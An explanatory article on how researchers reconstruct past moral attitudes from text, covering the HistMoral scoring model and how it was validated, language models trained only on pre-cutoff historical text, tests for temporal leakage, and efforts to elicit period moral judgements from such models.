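*H* is a table with one vector per word, *Â* is a normalised table of the connections (including one from each word to itself), *W* holds the parameters, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Each layer mixes a word's vector with its neighbours' vectors and transforms the result. After two layers, the vector for "smoking" also contains information from its neighbours' neighbours. The version that performed best then adds a transformed copy of the original BERT vector and converts the sum into a moral score.

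The researchers trained the model only on the newest text (the 2000s in COHA and 2007 in the *New York Times*). For relevance, they had survey scores for 4,681 words that occur in COHA. They used four fifths of these to fit the parameters and the rest for testing. They then ran the model unchanged on every earlier decade. The published scores are relative, so 0 is the average concept and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

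### How well the scores match people's answers

On the test words, the COHA model's scores correlate with the survey at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity. The *New York Times* model does about as well. A correlation of 0.67 means the model accounts for about 45% of the variation in people's answers. That is enough to rank "sinner" and "divorce" above "exist", but the score for any single word can be quite inaccurate.

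Averaging over groups of words removes some of this error. Across 117 categories, such as crimes, furniture and days of the week, HistMoral's rank correlation with the survey rises to 0.74. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.57 on the same task. The comparison slightly favors HistMoral, which was trained on scores from this survey.

All these figures compare the model with associations, which are only a proxy for moral judgement. Ramezani and Xu tested this proxy by scoring words directly from the association survey. Their scores predicted answers to the World Values Survey's ethical questions, on issues such as abortion, better than every rival except GPT-4. But the scores' correlations with people's labels of whether tweets, Reddit posts and short rules of conduct were about morality were only 0.24 to 0.48. HistMoral is therefore subject to error both in estimating associations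 and in using them as a proxy for moral judgement.

For earlier decades, Ramezani and colleagues tested the scores on cases where they thought they knew the answer. They compared each of 22 diseases, from cholera to HIV, with random words from the same decade. The diseases had much higher moral relevance (by 2.24 standard deviations) and more negative polarity. Both differences remained when the comparison words were about as unpleasant as the diseases.

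This test is easier to pass than it looks, because the dictionary's purity list includes words about contamination, among them "disease". A model trained with that list will probably rate cholera as morally relevant even if writers of the time thought of it as bad luck. The names of presidents and other world leaders also scored 0.75 standard deviations higher than popular first names from the same years, which is reassuring but not very surprising.

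Countries and peoples had slightly higher moral relevance (by 0.15 standard deviations) and slightly more negative polarity (by 0.17) in decades when they fought a major war than in decades of peace. This test has the same weakness as the disease test. HistMoral counts "war" as a negative moral word, so a country's score may fall simply because its name appears near "war". Comparing winners with losers avoids this problem, since both sides were at war. The losers had higher relevance and more negative polarity. After the researchers controlled for pleasantness, polarity still helped to predict who had lost. The prediction was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the corpus is American, the difference between winners and losers may partly reflect how Americans wrote about their enemies.

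Another of their examples is "axis", whose moral relevance jumps in the 1940s, when the word named Germany and its allies, and again in the 2000s, after George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". The dates are right, but the jumps reflect a change in what the word referred to, much as with "gay", and not a change in people's moral views of what it had referred to before.

### Pleasantness, frequency and nearby moral words

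A score could also rise for reasons that have little to do with morality, so the researchers tested several. Unpleasant words are slightly more likely to be morally relevant (a correlation of −0.14 between pleasantness and relevance). Polarity and pleasantness correlate at 0.45, so they overlap but are clearly distinct. The pleasantness scores for old text come from a tool designed for social media posts, so they are probably rough for the 1850s. Word frequency hardly matters, with a correlation of 0.08, so a concept does not seem more moral just because writers mention it often.

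Ramezani and colleagues also tested whether HistMoral just detects that a word often appears near moral words. "Cigarettes" might often appear near "law", for example, without anyone condemning smoking. For each concept, they calculated how much of its connection weight leads to words in the moral dictionary. Over all concepts and decades, this figure correlates with the relevance score at 0.53. Among diseases and political leaders, however, the correlations are 0.08 and 0.04, neither statistically significant. They conclude that the model captures a deeper association than proximity.

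That may be right, but the scores of diseases may instead reflect modern associations. If the neighbouring moral words don't account for the scores, the most likely source is the BERT vectors. BERT learned the meanings of "cholera" and "smoking" from modern text, so its vector for "smoking" in a sentence from 1860 may carry associations with lung cancer and nicotine addiction, which the writer knew nothing about. Replacing BERT with a model trained only on old text would reduce this risk, but the last step would still depend on a modern survey.

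### What changed over 150 years

The researchers produced curves for more than 20,000 concepts and put them in an online viewer. When they averaged the curves by category, diseases had high moral relevance and one of the clearer upward trends from the 1850s to the 2000s. Supernatural beings, a category that includes "god", "devil", "ghost" and "alien", were also morally relevant but became less so.

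The decline for supernatural beings is what most people would expect in a society that became more secular. The rise for diseases is harder to accept. During the epidemics of 1832 and 1849, many American preachers called cholera God's punishment for drunkenness and vice, so at least one important disease started out heavily moralized. A changing mix of words could produce part of the rise, just as a changing mix of genres can. HIV, for example, entered the language in the 1980s amid much moral argument, which could raise the average for diseases even if no older disease had changed. The categories are also modern. They come from 64 people who listed as many members of each category as they could in a minute, and the words they listed can mean something else in older texts, as "alien" meant a foreigner in newspapers of the 1850s.

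Concepts in the same category follow more similar curves than concepts in randomly assembled groups. Words for family relationships, for example, follow similar curves to one another and to words for other social relationships. The researchers could also guess a concept's category from moral scores alone 46.7% of the time, while always guessing the most common category would be right 9.1% of the time. People plausibly moralize whole areas of life at once, as when concern about smoking extends to cigars and pipes. But part of the pattern comes from how the model works. The network mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, so words that writers use together will get similar scores whether or not people judged them alike.

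The *New York Times* results cover shorter periods, and one contradicted what earlier experiments had suggested, which was that people will pay less for things with bad moral associations and more for things with good ones. Ramezani and colleagues compared yearly changes in polarity with changes in American retail prices for goods such as bread, beef and petrol, using 704 cases in which a product's moral relevance had risen. Prices tended to rise when polarity fell. The correlation was only −0.14, but the relationship remained after they controlled for the product, the year, the previous price and pleasantness.

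The researchers suggest that shoppers may resent goods that have become expensive, that governments may tax goods people disapprove of, or that a single event may affect both the price and the coverage. In the newspaper's articles, they found examples such as the contamination of red meat in 2005. Retail prices also depend on supply, so they are a poor measure of what buyers are willing to pay. The result doesn't refute the earlier experiments, but it shows how little one can learn about causes from a moral curve, even in a period with good records. The researchers call their method primarily descriptive.

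They also found that words which gained moral relevance in the newspaper during a year tended to become more frequent in speeches in Congress. Topics such as the economy, education and the environment had higher moral relevance in years when Democrats won the presidency than when Republicans did. The statistical tests for this look very strong because each topic contains dozens or hundreds of phrases. But there were only five elections, and Democrats won two of them, so any other difference between those years could produce the same pattern.

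### Whether a modern survey can validate scores for 1860

The correlations of 0.67 and 0.68 are for words the model had not trained on, in text from the 2000s. They are good evidence that HistMoral can score new words in text from that decade. Its scores for earlier decades are reliable only if the link between how people write about something and what they associate with it has stayed much the same for 150 years. If Victorians expressed disapproval in other words, or took it for granted and left it out, the model could be wrong about the 1860s and still match the modern survey.

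Xie and colleagues' decade-by-decade test of seed words can't fill this gap because it checks the vocabulary, not what people thought. They also couldn't run it on COHA, which lacked vectors for some moral categories in its earliest decades. Checking what people thought requires evidence from outside the corpus.

| Evidence | Example | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
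| Opinion polls | Gallup asked Americans about the death penalty in 1936 | How many people approved, and whether approval rose or fell | Everything before the mid-1930s, and topics that pollsters ignored |
| Popular votes | In 1867, Kansas voters rejected votes for women and for Black men, both by roughly two to one | Where most voters stood on one question on one day | The views of people who could not vote, which in Kansas meant all women and all Black men |
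| Laws | In 1970, the United States banned cigarette advertising on radio and television | That opposition was strong enough to win in a legislature by that date | How many people agreed, and whether their reasons were moral |
| Known events | The Second World War | Whether a score changes at the right time | Whether it changes by the right amount |
| Moral writing of the time | Anti-tobacco journals | That some people condemned a practice, and why | How many others agreed with them |

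In a supplement, Ramezani and colleagues compare their scores with surveys of public concern and report that rises in moral association correspond to growing concern. This is the most direct evidence that the curves follow opinion over time, but it can only cover the period since polling began. Concern is also closer to relevance than to polarity. People on both sides of the abortion debate are concerned about abortion, so a rise in concern can't confirm that a concept moved towards vice.

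Tobacco shows how older evidence can test a reconstruction. The historian Jordan Goodman, quoted in *the pernicious weed* (2024), doubts that the United States had a real anti-tobacco movement in the mid-nineteenth century. There was little more than an *Anti-Tobacco Journal*, which appeared irregularly between 1857 and 1872 and mainly criticized chewing tobacco, chiefly as a dirty habit. An accurate reconstruction of the 1860s should therefore find at most a weak moral association for "smoking", and perhaps a stronger one for "chewing" or "spitting". A high score for "smoking" in that decade would suggest that modern associations had affected the result. This is a useful test of a single word, but it requires a historian to have studied the subject, and nobody has done that for 20,000 concepts.

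Agreement with other old texts is weaker evidence than it may seem. Burnett and Atari (2026), in *The Moral Values of Congress*, scored 17 million statements from Congress since 1873 and a large collection of historical newspapers. They found that care language became more common in both, and that changes in the amount of moral language in newspapers came before similar changes in Congress. Because care language rose in both, the rise is less likely to be a quirk of one corpus, but both sources again record people who wrote or spoke for a living.

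Human readers could provide another check. In *Moral reckoning*, Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues had people mark moral rhetoric in German political manifestos and compared their labels with the results of dictionary methods. Historians could do the same with American newspapers from the 1860s. Their labels would be evidence about the right period, though only about what writers condemned and not what readers believed.

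The best check would use word associations from the past. Ramezani and Xu had something like this for a very short period, because part of the Spanish-language survey ran both before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared words connected with the pandemic, such as "protocol", with unrelated words, such as "rain". About 40% of the pandemic words gained moral associations, but so did about 43% of the unrelated words. The gains were larger for the pandemic words, although the statistical evidence for this is modest (*p* = 0.04). The comparison suggests that association scores can reflect a real change within a few years. It doesn't test HistMoral's reconstruction, because both sets of scores came from people's answers, not from text.

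Some historical association data exists, although Ramezani and colleagues treat it as unavailable. In 1910, Grace Kent and Aaron Rosanoff published the responses of 1,000 people to 100 words, including "tobacco", "whiskey", "thief" and "justice". From 1973, researchers at the University of South Florida collected associations for about 5,000 words from American students. Anyone could use the formulas above to calculate relevance and polarity from these answers and compare them with HistMoral's scores for the same decades. The 1910 list is short, and most of its words are as neutral as "table" and "butterfly", so it would allow only a coarse test. The Florida data would allow a much better one, but only for the last few decades HistMoral covers. Both datasets are American, like the corpus, so they couldn't show whether the method works in other languages or countries.

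## Language models trained only on text from before a given date

HistMoral depends on BERT, which learned the meanings of words from modern text. A period-only model, trained from scratch only on text from before a cutoff date, should avoid that problem. Some researchers call it a vintage or historical language model. Unlike a set of word vectors, it can also respond to a full question, including one that no writer of the time addressed. The main difficulty is temporal leakage, where information or attitudes from after the cutoff enter the model anyway.

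These models are costly to train and weak by current standards. General models are already trained on plenty of old text, so prompting one to answer as a person from 1913 would be much easier than training a new model.

### Why a modern model playing a part is not enough

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could imitate books from 1905 to 1914. They gave it a paragraph from a book along with its date, and told it to continue in the same style. They then dated the continuations with another model, which they had trained on COHA to guess the date of a passage. Its guesses for genuine passages peaked in the early twentieth century, and its guesses for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of dates was 0.310, where 0 would be a perfect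 match. When GPT-4o was given twenty example passages instead of one, the match was slightly worse (0.350). GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, although its continuations made less sense.

Fine-tuning worked better. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after training on about 2,000 passages from the period. But a program that guesses dates probably relies on surface features of style, so the researchers also tested human readers. They chose 250 passages about things that people understood differently a century ago. One was about beri-beri, a disease of malnutrition that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Another, from 1913, described a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. Expert readers had to pick out the genuine passage when it was shown beside three AI answers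 to the same question.

| Answer | How often readers chose it as genuine |
|---|---|
| Genuine passage, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the period | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The fine-tuned model's answers fooled readers fairly often, but readers could still tell the difference. When they judged answers one at a time, they agreed with one another only 79% of the time. Part of the difficulty was judging attitudes. Underwood and colleagues say their readers faced questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone who checks a model's moral views against a period that no reader lived through will face the same problem.

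A modern model also has hindsight, which is harder to remove than its modern style. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* by telling three models to answer as though their knowledge ended on an earlier date. When a question was directly about something that had changed since then, such as who was president, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. When a later event affected the answer only indirectly, they switched 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told to answer as though its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. An answer of 2021 relies on information about the pandemic.

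Models that reason before they answer did better on the indirect questions, and better prompts also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), Asai, Lin and colleagues had models first restate their cutoff or recall relevant facts from before it. Even with the best prompt for each, the three models still failed 29% to 41% of the indirect questions. Hindsight probably influences moral answers in the same indirect way. For example, a model can discuss eugenics without mentioning the Nazis, and its answer can still reflect what they did in the name of eugenics.

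Fine-tuning doesn't erase what a modern model learned earlier. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained from scratch on separate periods kept those periods apart better than fine-tuned modern models. This limitation also applies to ProgressGym, which fine-tunes modern models to try to learn how morals change over time.

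### The models so far

Two of the largest models trained only on historical text are talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie-1930 in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM in June 2026. It has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff.

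Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, and StoriesLM are families of models with different cutoff dates. A family is better suited to studying change than a single model, because a researcher can give every member the same test and compare the results. StoriesLM's members are small BERT-type models, though, so they can't hold a conversation. TimeCapsuleLLM covers only London in the first three quarters of the nineteenth century. In October 2026, Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* added models of Polish, and Liu's *Lüshi-1840* added one of Classical Chinese.

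| Model | Text | Period or cutoff | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | Newspapers | Cutoffs from 1900 to 1963 | 110 million |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London texts | 1800–1875 | Up to 1.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens, mostly Harvard's books | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion |
| talkie-1930 | 260 billion tokens | Up to the end of 1930 | 13 billion |
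| Wieszcz-XIX | 3.1 billion words of Polish, mostly periodicals | 1800–1918 | 47 to 349 million |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.28 billion characters of Classical Chinese | Before 1840 | 983 million |

In April, Levine and colleagues wrote that they were training a larger talkie, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September, their web page still gave the release date as "this summer". In *Time Machine Experiments*, published the same month, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) still called the existing version one of the largest models of its kind. There was no public trace of the larger model by early December.

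### Dating and cleaning the text

English library books usually come with a year of publication, so the first step is to discard everything published after the cutoff. But the year in the catalogue isn't always the year the text was written, because some records are wrong and an old book may contain a recent editor's introduction or footnotes.

Luo and colleagues delete library stamps, donors' names, web addresses and publishers' details, but they found that later text can still get in. For journals and other series, the date they filtered on can be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so its later volumes passed the filter, and one of them is probably why TypewriterLM can date the Czechoslovak republic to 1918. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*,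 which began in 1789.

Levine and colleagues built a program that looks for anachronistic words and phrases in each document, but it missed some. Their model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list New Deal laws, and give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

A stricter filter would discard genuine old text, which often contains words and dates that look modern. Kocur had to drop "stalin" from a list of words that mark Polish text as later than 1918, because it was already a surname in the press in 1914. A filter can also misclassify a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968, or an encyclopedia in which the scanning software misread 1289 as 1989. Kocur estimates that, after filtering, 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus is still later text from a library of transcribed literature, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation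 from the late 1930s.

Classical Chinese texts are harder to date because the large open collections don't include publication dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The model's intended cutoff was 1840, but the resulting corpus contained thousands of references to later reigns. Only about 1.5% of the corpus came from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, so the model had hardly any text from the two centuries before its cutoff.

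For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a modern Anthropic model, classify 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and opening characters. Claude supplied only labels, so none of its prose entered the corpus. Later text is still a problem because many of the books are twentieth-century editions, whose editors wrote notes in the same literary style as the original. Liu searched for later text using signs that the cleaning rules had not relied on, and found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

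### From scanned pages to a trained model

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all the text has to be transcribed from page images, usually by software that recognises the letters. The older software makes many mistakes. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, the Emerald City appears as "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues compared models trained on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on raw machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but they found that it tends to insert modern facts, so they are building their own transcription system.

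TypewriterLM's developers kept only those Harvard books whose transcriptions had a high quality score. This filter presumably favours well-printed books over cheaply printed ones, in a corpus already weighted heavily towards books that a university library chose to keep.

The next step is to build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Luo and colleagues' tokenizer starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, until it has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They trained it on their own corpus. A tokenizer from the modern web would probably have single tokens for words like "internet", so its vocabulary would contain a little information from after the cutoff date. They used OpenAI's rule for splitting the text before merging, which seems harmless.

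In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus. Old text is scarce, so TypewriterLM trained on its corpus about 2.6 times over. On easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%, TypewriterLM answers 43% correctly and talkie answers 56%. Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with fewer parameters than either, gets 77%.

Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation, to find out how much of this gap comes from the old text. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The remaining gap may come from scanning errors and the subjects that old books cover.

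A cutoff date also describes only the newest text in a model's training data. TypewriterLM's corpus starts in 1700, and most of it comes from the nineteenth century. Its answers about marriage or empire will therefore be closer to a blend of several generations' views than to those of people in 1913, unless the prompt steers it toward a particular decade.

### Teaching the model to answer questions

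Developers usually base post-training on examples written by modern people or modern models, which would bring modern attitudes along with the question-and-answer format.

Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers made from old books with a suitable structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. Talkie then answered a wide range of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and further training made the preferred kind of answer more likely. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

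This can cause leakage even if Claude never mentions a modern fact. If the judge favors polite and balanced answers, training will make talkie more polite and balanced, and a researcher could mistake this for the tolerance of people in 1930. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from an AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this stage, an earlier version wrote in listicles. They hope to use period-only models as judges instead.

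Luo and colleagues have a much stricter rule. Each answer in their training examples comes from a passage in an old document, and it may contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". If *V*(*p*) is the set of words in passage *p* and *A* is the list of grammatical words, every word in the answer must belong to

*V*(*p*) ∪ *A*.

Any number in the answer must also occur in the passage. A program discards answers that break the rule, with some allowance for scanning errors and word endings.

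This pipeline also relies on modern language models. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people then reviewed them. A language model ranked the candidate answers, and the developers kept the top-ranked ones. TypewriterLM generated the questions for a larger set of 287,860 examples, but it had learned to do so from the first 1,000, and a language model again filtered the question-answer pairs for quality.

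The rule also controls only vocabulary, so it can't guarantee that an answer expresses a view from the period. If a passage from 1890 argued that women are not the equals of men, the program would accept the answer "Women are the equals of men" because all of its words appear in the passage. Most answers probably stay much closer to their sources than that, and fifteen of the examples use replies copied word for word from Hansard debates of the 1850s and 1860s.

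The strictness may reduce quality somewhat. In a comparison judged by a small OpenAI model, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900. GPT-1900 is a period-only model with less than half as many parameters, but it had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely.

### Measuring the cutoff in bits per byte

Developers can inspect the corpus for leaks, but they also want evidence from the finished model. The usual test gives it short descriptions of events from different years and measures how improbable the model's predictions make them. The unit is bits per byte:

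bits per byte = −Σ ln *p*(token) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

The sum runs over the tokens in the description, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token based on the text before it. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits, and each extra bit halves the text's probability. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so the measure allows comparisons between models that split text differently.

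The description "War ends" has 8 bytes. If a model gives "War" a probability of 1/16 and "ends" a probability of 1/64, the negative natural logs of those probabilities sum to 2.77 + 4.16 = 6.93, and 6.93 / (0.693 × 8) is 1.25 bits per byte. If the model gave "ends" a probability of 1/128 instead, the result would be 1.375.

Luo and colleagues applied this measure to 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025.

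| Model (before post-training, where versions differ) | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

Talkie's increase of 0.467 bits per byte adds up to 28 bits over a 60-byte description, which makes the text about 270 million times less probable. To check whether Wikipedia describes recent events in less predictable language, the researchers ran the same test on Llama 3.1, a modern model. Its curve stays fairly flat and declines slightly for recent decades. Levine and colleagues found a similar increase for talkie with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. The increase was most pronounced for the 1950s and 1960s, followed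 by a plateau.

Some of the increase must come from new words rather than the events themselves. Kocur's largest Polish model takes about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode vocabulary from after 1918 than vocabulary from the period, a gap that modern Polish models don't show.

The increase is also gradual, and Liu's experiments explain why. Liu took chronicles that historians compiled after 1840 but that also cover earlier years, and divided the Chinese model's score on them by a modern model's. This relative score was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.44), but it had been rising since the late eighteenth century, from 0.95 in the 1790s to 1.04 in the 1820s and 1.20 in the 1840s. The court chronicles in the corpus stop at 1820 because officials didn't compile those of the next reign until 1856. When Liu trained a smaller model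 with later court records added, the ratio between the two periods fell from 1.33 to 1.16.

The measure therefore shows how much text about a given time a model was trained on, and it is too coarse to detect small leaks. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the later books and editors' notes that remained in the corpus.

Asking models about events directly is a more sensitive test. Luo and colleagues gave each model descriptions of 1,744 events without their dates and asked for the year and an explanation. Under their lenient standard, an answer counted if it added any correct detail to the description.

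| Model (after post-training) | Correct detail, events before cutoff | Correct detail, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set of examples | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The 0.9% is fairly good evidence that talkie has few leaks, because it can recall much of what it read. TypewriterLM's 0.6% is weaker evidence. It adds nothing correct about four fifths of the earlier events, so it would also fail to reveal most of its leaks. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in as well, and no test based on a list of events would detect those.

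### How period-only models compare with general ones

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Most of the questions specify whose perspective the answer should reflect. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. The correct answer, from the historian's own book, gives the credit to Indians, while a wrong answer from an 1882 colonial report gives it to Macaulay.

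The researchers scored open models by checking whether each model gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also scored models by having them write their own answers, which Claude compared with genuine and wrong ones.

| Scoring | Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the genuine answer | talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
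| | talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Free answers | talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| | GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The comparison between talkie and its twin is the best evidence that training on old text helps, since the two models differ only in their training data. Some of talkie's advantage comes from style, which the benchmark is partly meant to measure. A model trained on the web can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to a right one in Victorian prose.

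GPT-6 Astra is far ahead in free answers. It also matches the style of the requested date more accurately than talkie does, scoring 99.3 against 87.7, while GPT-4o scored 19.6. Underwood and colleagues' 2025 finding that prompting fails to produce period style therefore no longer holds for the best models. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable in general, and talkie often has trouble with the instructions, so this doesn't show that training only on old text is a disadvantage. Talkie still beat GPT-4o on the writing questions.

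Even the best general models fall short on the writing questions, where genuine answers average 90 points and no model scored above 71.7. Underwood and colleagues found that the recent models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where people of the time would not have, and the women are implausibly pious. A researcher who used such answers to measure moral change would overestimate it.

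One convincing Victorian answer from a general model also doesn't show how common that answer was. The probabilities of a good period-only model could in principle show this. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it varies with date, country and genre. They don't think any model they tested, including talkie, is accurate enough for this yet.

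The benchmark barely tests whether a model avoids hindsight, which was the original reason for training these models. Only 62 of its 866 questions test whether a model declines to answer when the information didn't exist at the time. A general model could do well on the whole benchmark and still judge slavery or empire with knowledge of how they ended.

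## Asking period-only models for moral judgements

Researchers can put poll questions to a model trained only on what the people of 1850 left in print. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed that psychologists use such period-only models as stand-ins for people who are no longer alive to answer, and called the simulated respondents "faux individuals". Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes some of their examples, such as comparing how readily Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese would cooperate in economic games.

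Michael Varnum explained the appeal of period-only models in a Scientific American interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* Psychologists who study cultural change usually have to infer attitudes from indirect evidence, such as divorce records or the language of books. Modern models had reproduced the results of 70 large survey experiments, with a correlation of about 0.9 between simulated and real participants. Researchers could check those simulations against living people, but they have no survey answers from 1850 to check a model of that period against.

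### Whom an answer speaks for

Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff completes a sentence about votes for women with the word "absurd". This could mean that a typical author in its corpus would have written the same, that such views were common in print, or that most people held them. The last claim needs far more evidence than the first. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a similar distinction between textual, discursive and population-level claims, and argues that the models represent surviving archives, with their biases of literacy, genre and preservation, rather than past minds or populations.

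Even "a typical author" is a loose description, because the model learned to continue every kind of document in its corpus and its answer depends on what kind of writer the prompt suggests. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who had tested talkie before its release asked 100 copies what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. Asked who was president, talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover and sometimes James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. The historian also asked 70 copies about themselves. The personas they described were overwhelmingly male, a surprising number lived in London, and their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. Unless the prompt sets a date and a speaker, talkie's answers may be closer to the views of a Victorian professional man than to those of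 a typical author in 1930.

Varnum suggested two ways to correct for the bias towards educated authors. Researchers could reweight a model's answers using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today, or they could compare the answers with other historical evidence. Reweighting assumes that class shaped moral views in the past much as it does now, which is something a historian would want to find out. Comparing the answers with other evidence is sounder, where such evidence exists.

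Repeated answers also don't add up to an opinion poll. If a model approves of something in 70 answers out of 100, it is tempting to conclude that 70% of people approved. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested something more basic, which is whether models can produce answers in specified proportions. The measure of error is the total variation distance,

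TV = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* is the target share of answer *i* and *qᵢ* is its share of the model's answers. If the target is 60% yes and 40% no, and the model produces 90% and 10%, the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

In three families of modern models, post-training increased the average distance by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34. The base models, which had only been pretrained, weren't reliable either, and all of them failed the targets with five possible answers. A period-only model has a harder task, because it would have to infer the proportions from its corpus. Even if it inferred them perfectly, they would be proportions of printed text, not of people.

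### Turning poll questions into prompts

Yakura and colleagues developed a careful way to elicit moral judgements from talkie for their September 2026 paper on how people today see the past. They collected about 420 candidate questions, mostly ones that Gallup first asked between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972, then chose the questions on which public opinion had shifted most within each subject.

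They then dropped any question that a model of 1930 couldn't answer, and any question of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. They reworded some of the rest. For example, a 1936 question about "the birth control movement" became one about married couples limiting the number of their children, because few people today would recognise the movement. Of the 41 questions that survived, Yakura and colleagues used twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The topics were:

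- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- premarital sex, same-sex relations and the employment of openly gay teachers
- interracial marriage
- capital punishment, spanking and police permits for guns

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so the researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence. In 1936, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The prompt describes a married woman taking a paid job in that situation and stops after "is", leaving the model to supply the verdict. The prompts contain no moral words, so the researchers removed "wrong" from Gallup's 1969 question about whether sex before marriage was wrong.

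The results depended on small details of wording. Talkie completed a sentence containing "to end a pregnancy" as though the phrase meant childbirth, so the researchers added "deliberately". When they added "because" to get a reason, talkie repeated its verdict. Adding "The reason is that" instead worked better.

For each topic, the researchers first asked for a one-word judgement, then used that word in a second prompt to get a reason of at most twelve words. They did this 25 times at a temperature of 1, which means that each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The verdicts repeated but the reasons hardly ever did, so the researchers found the side talkie took most often and chose one coherent answer from that side without editing it.

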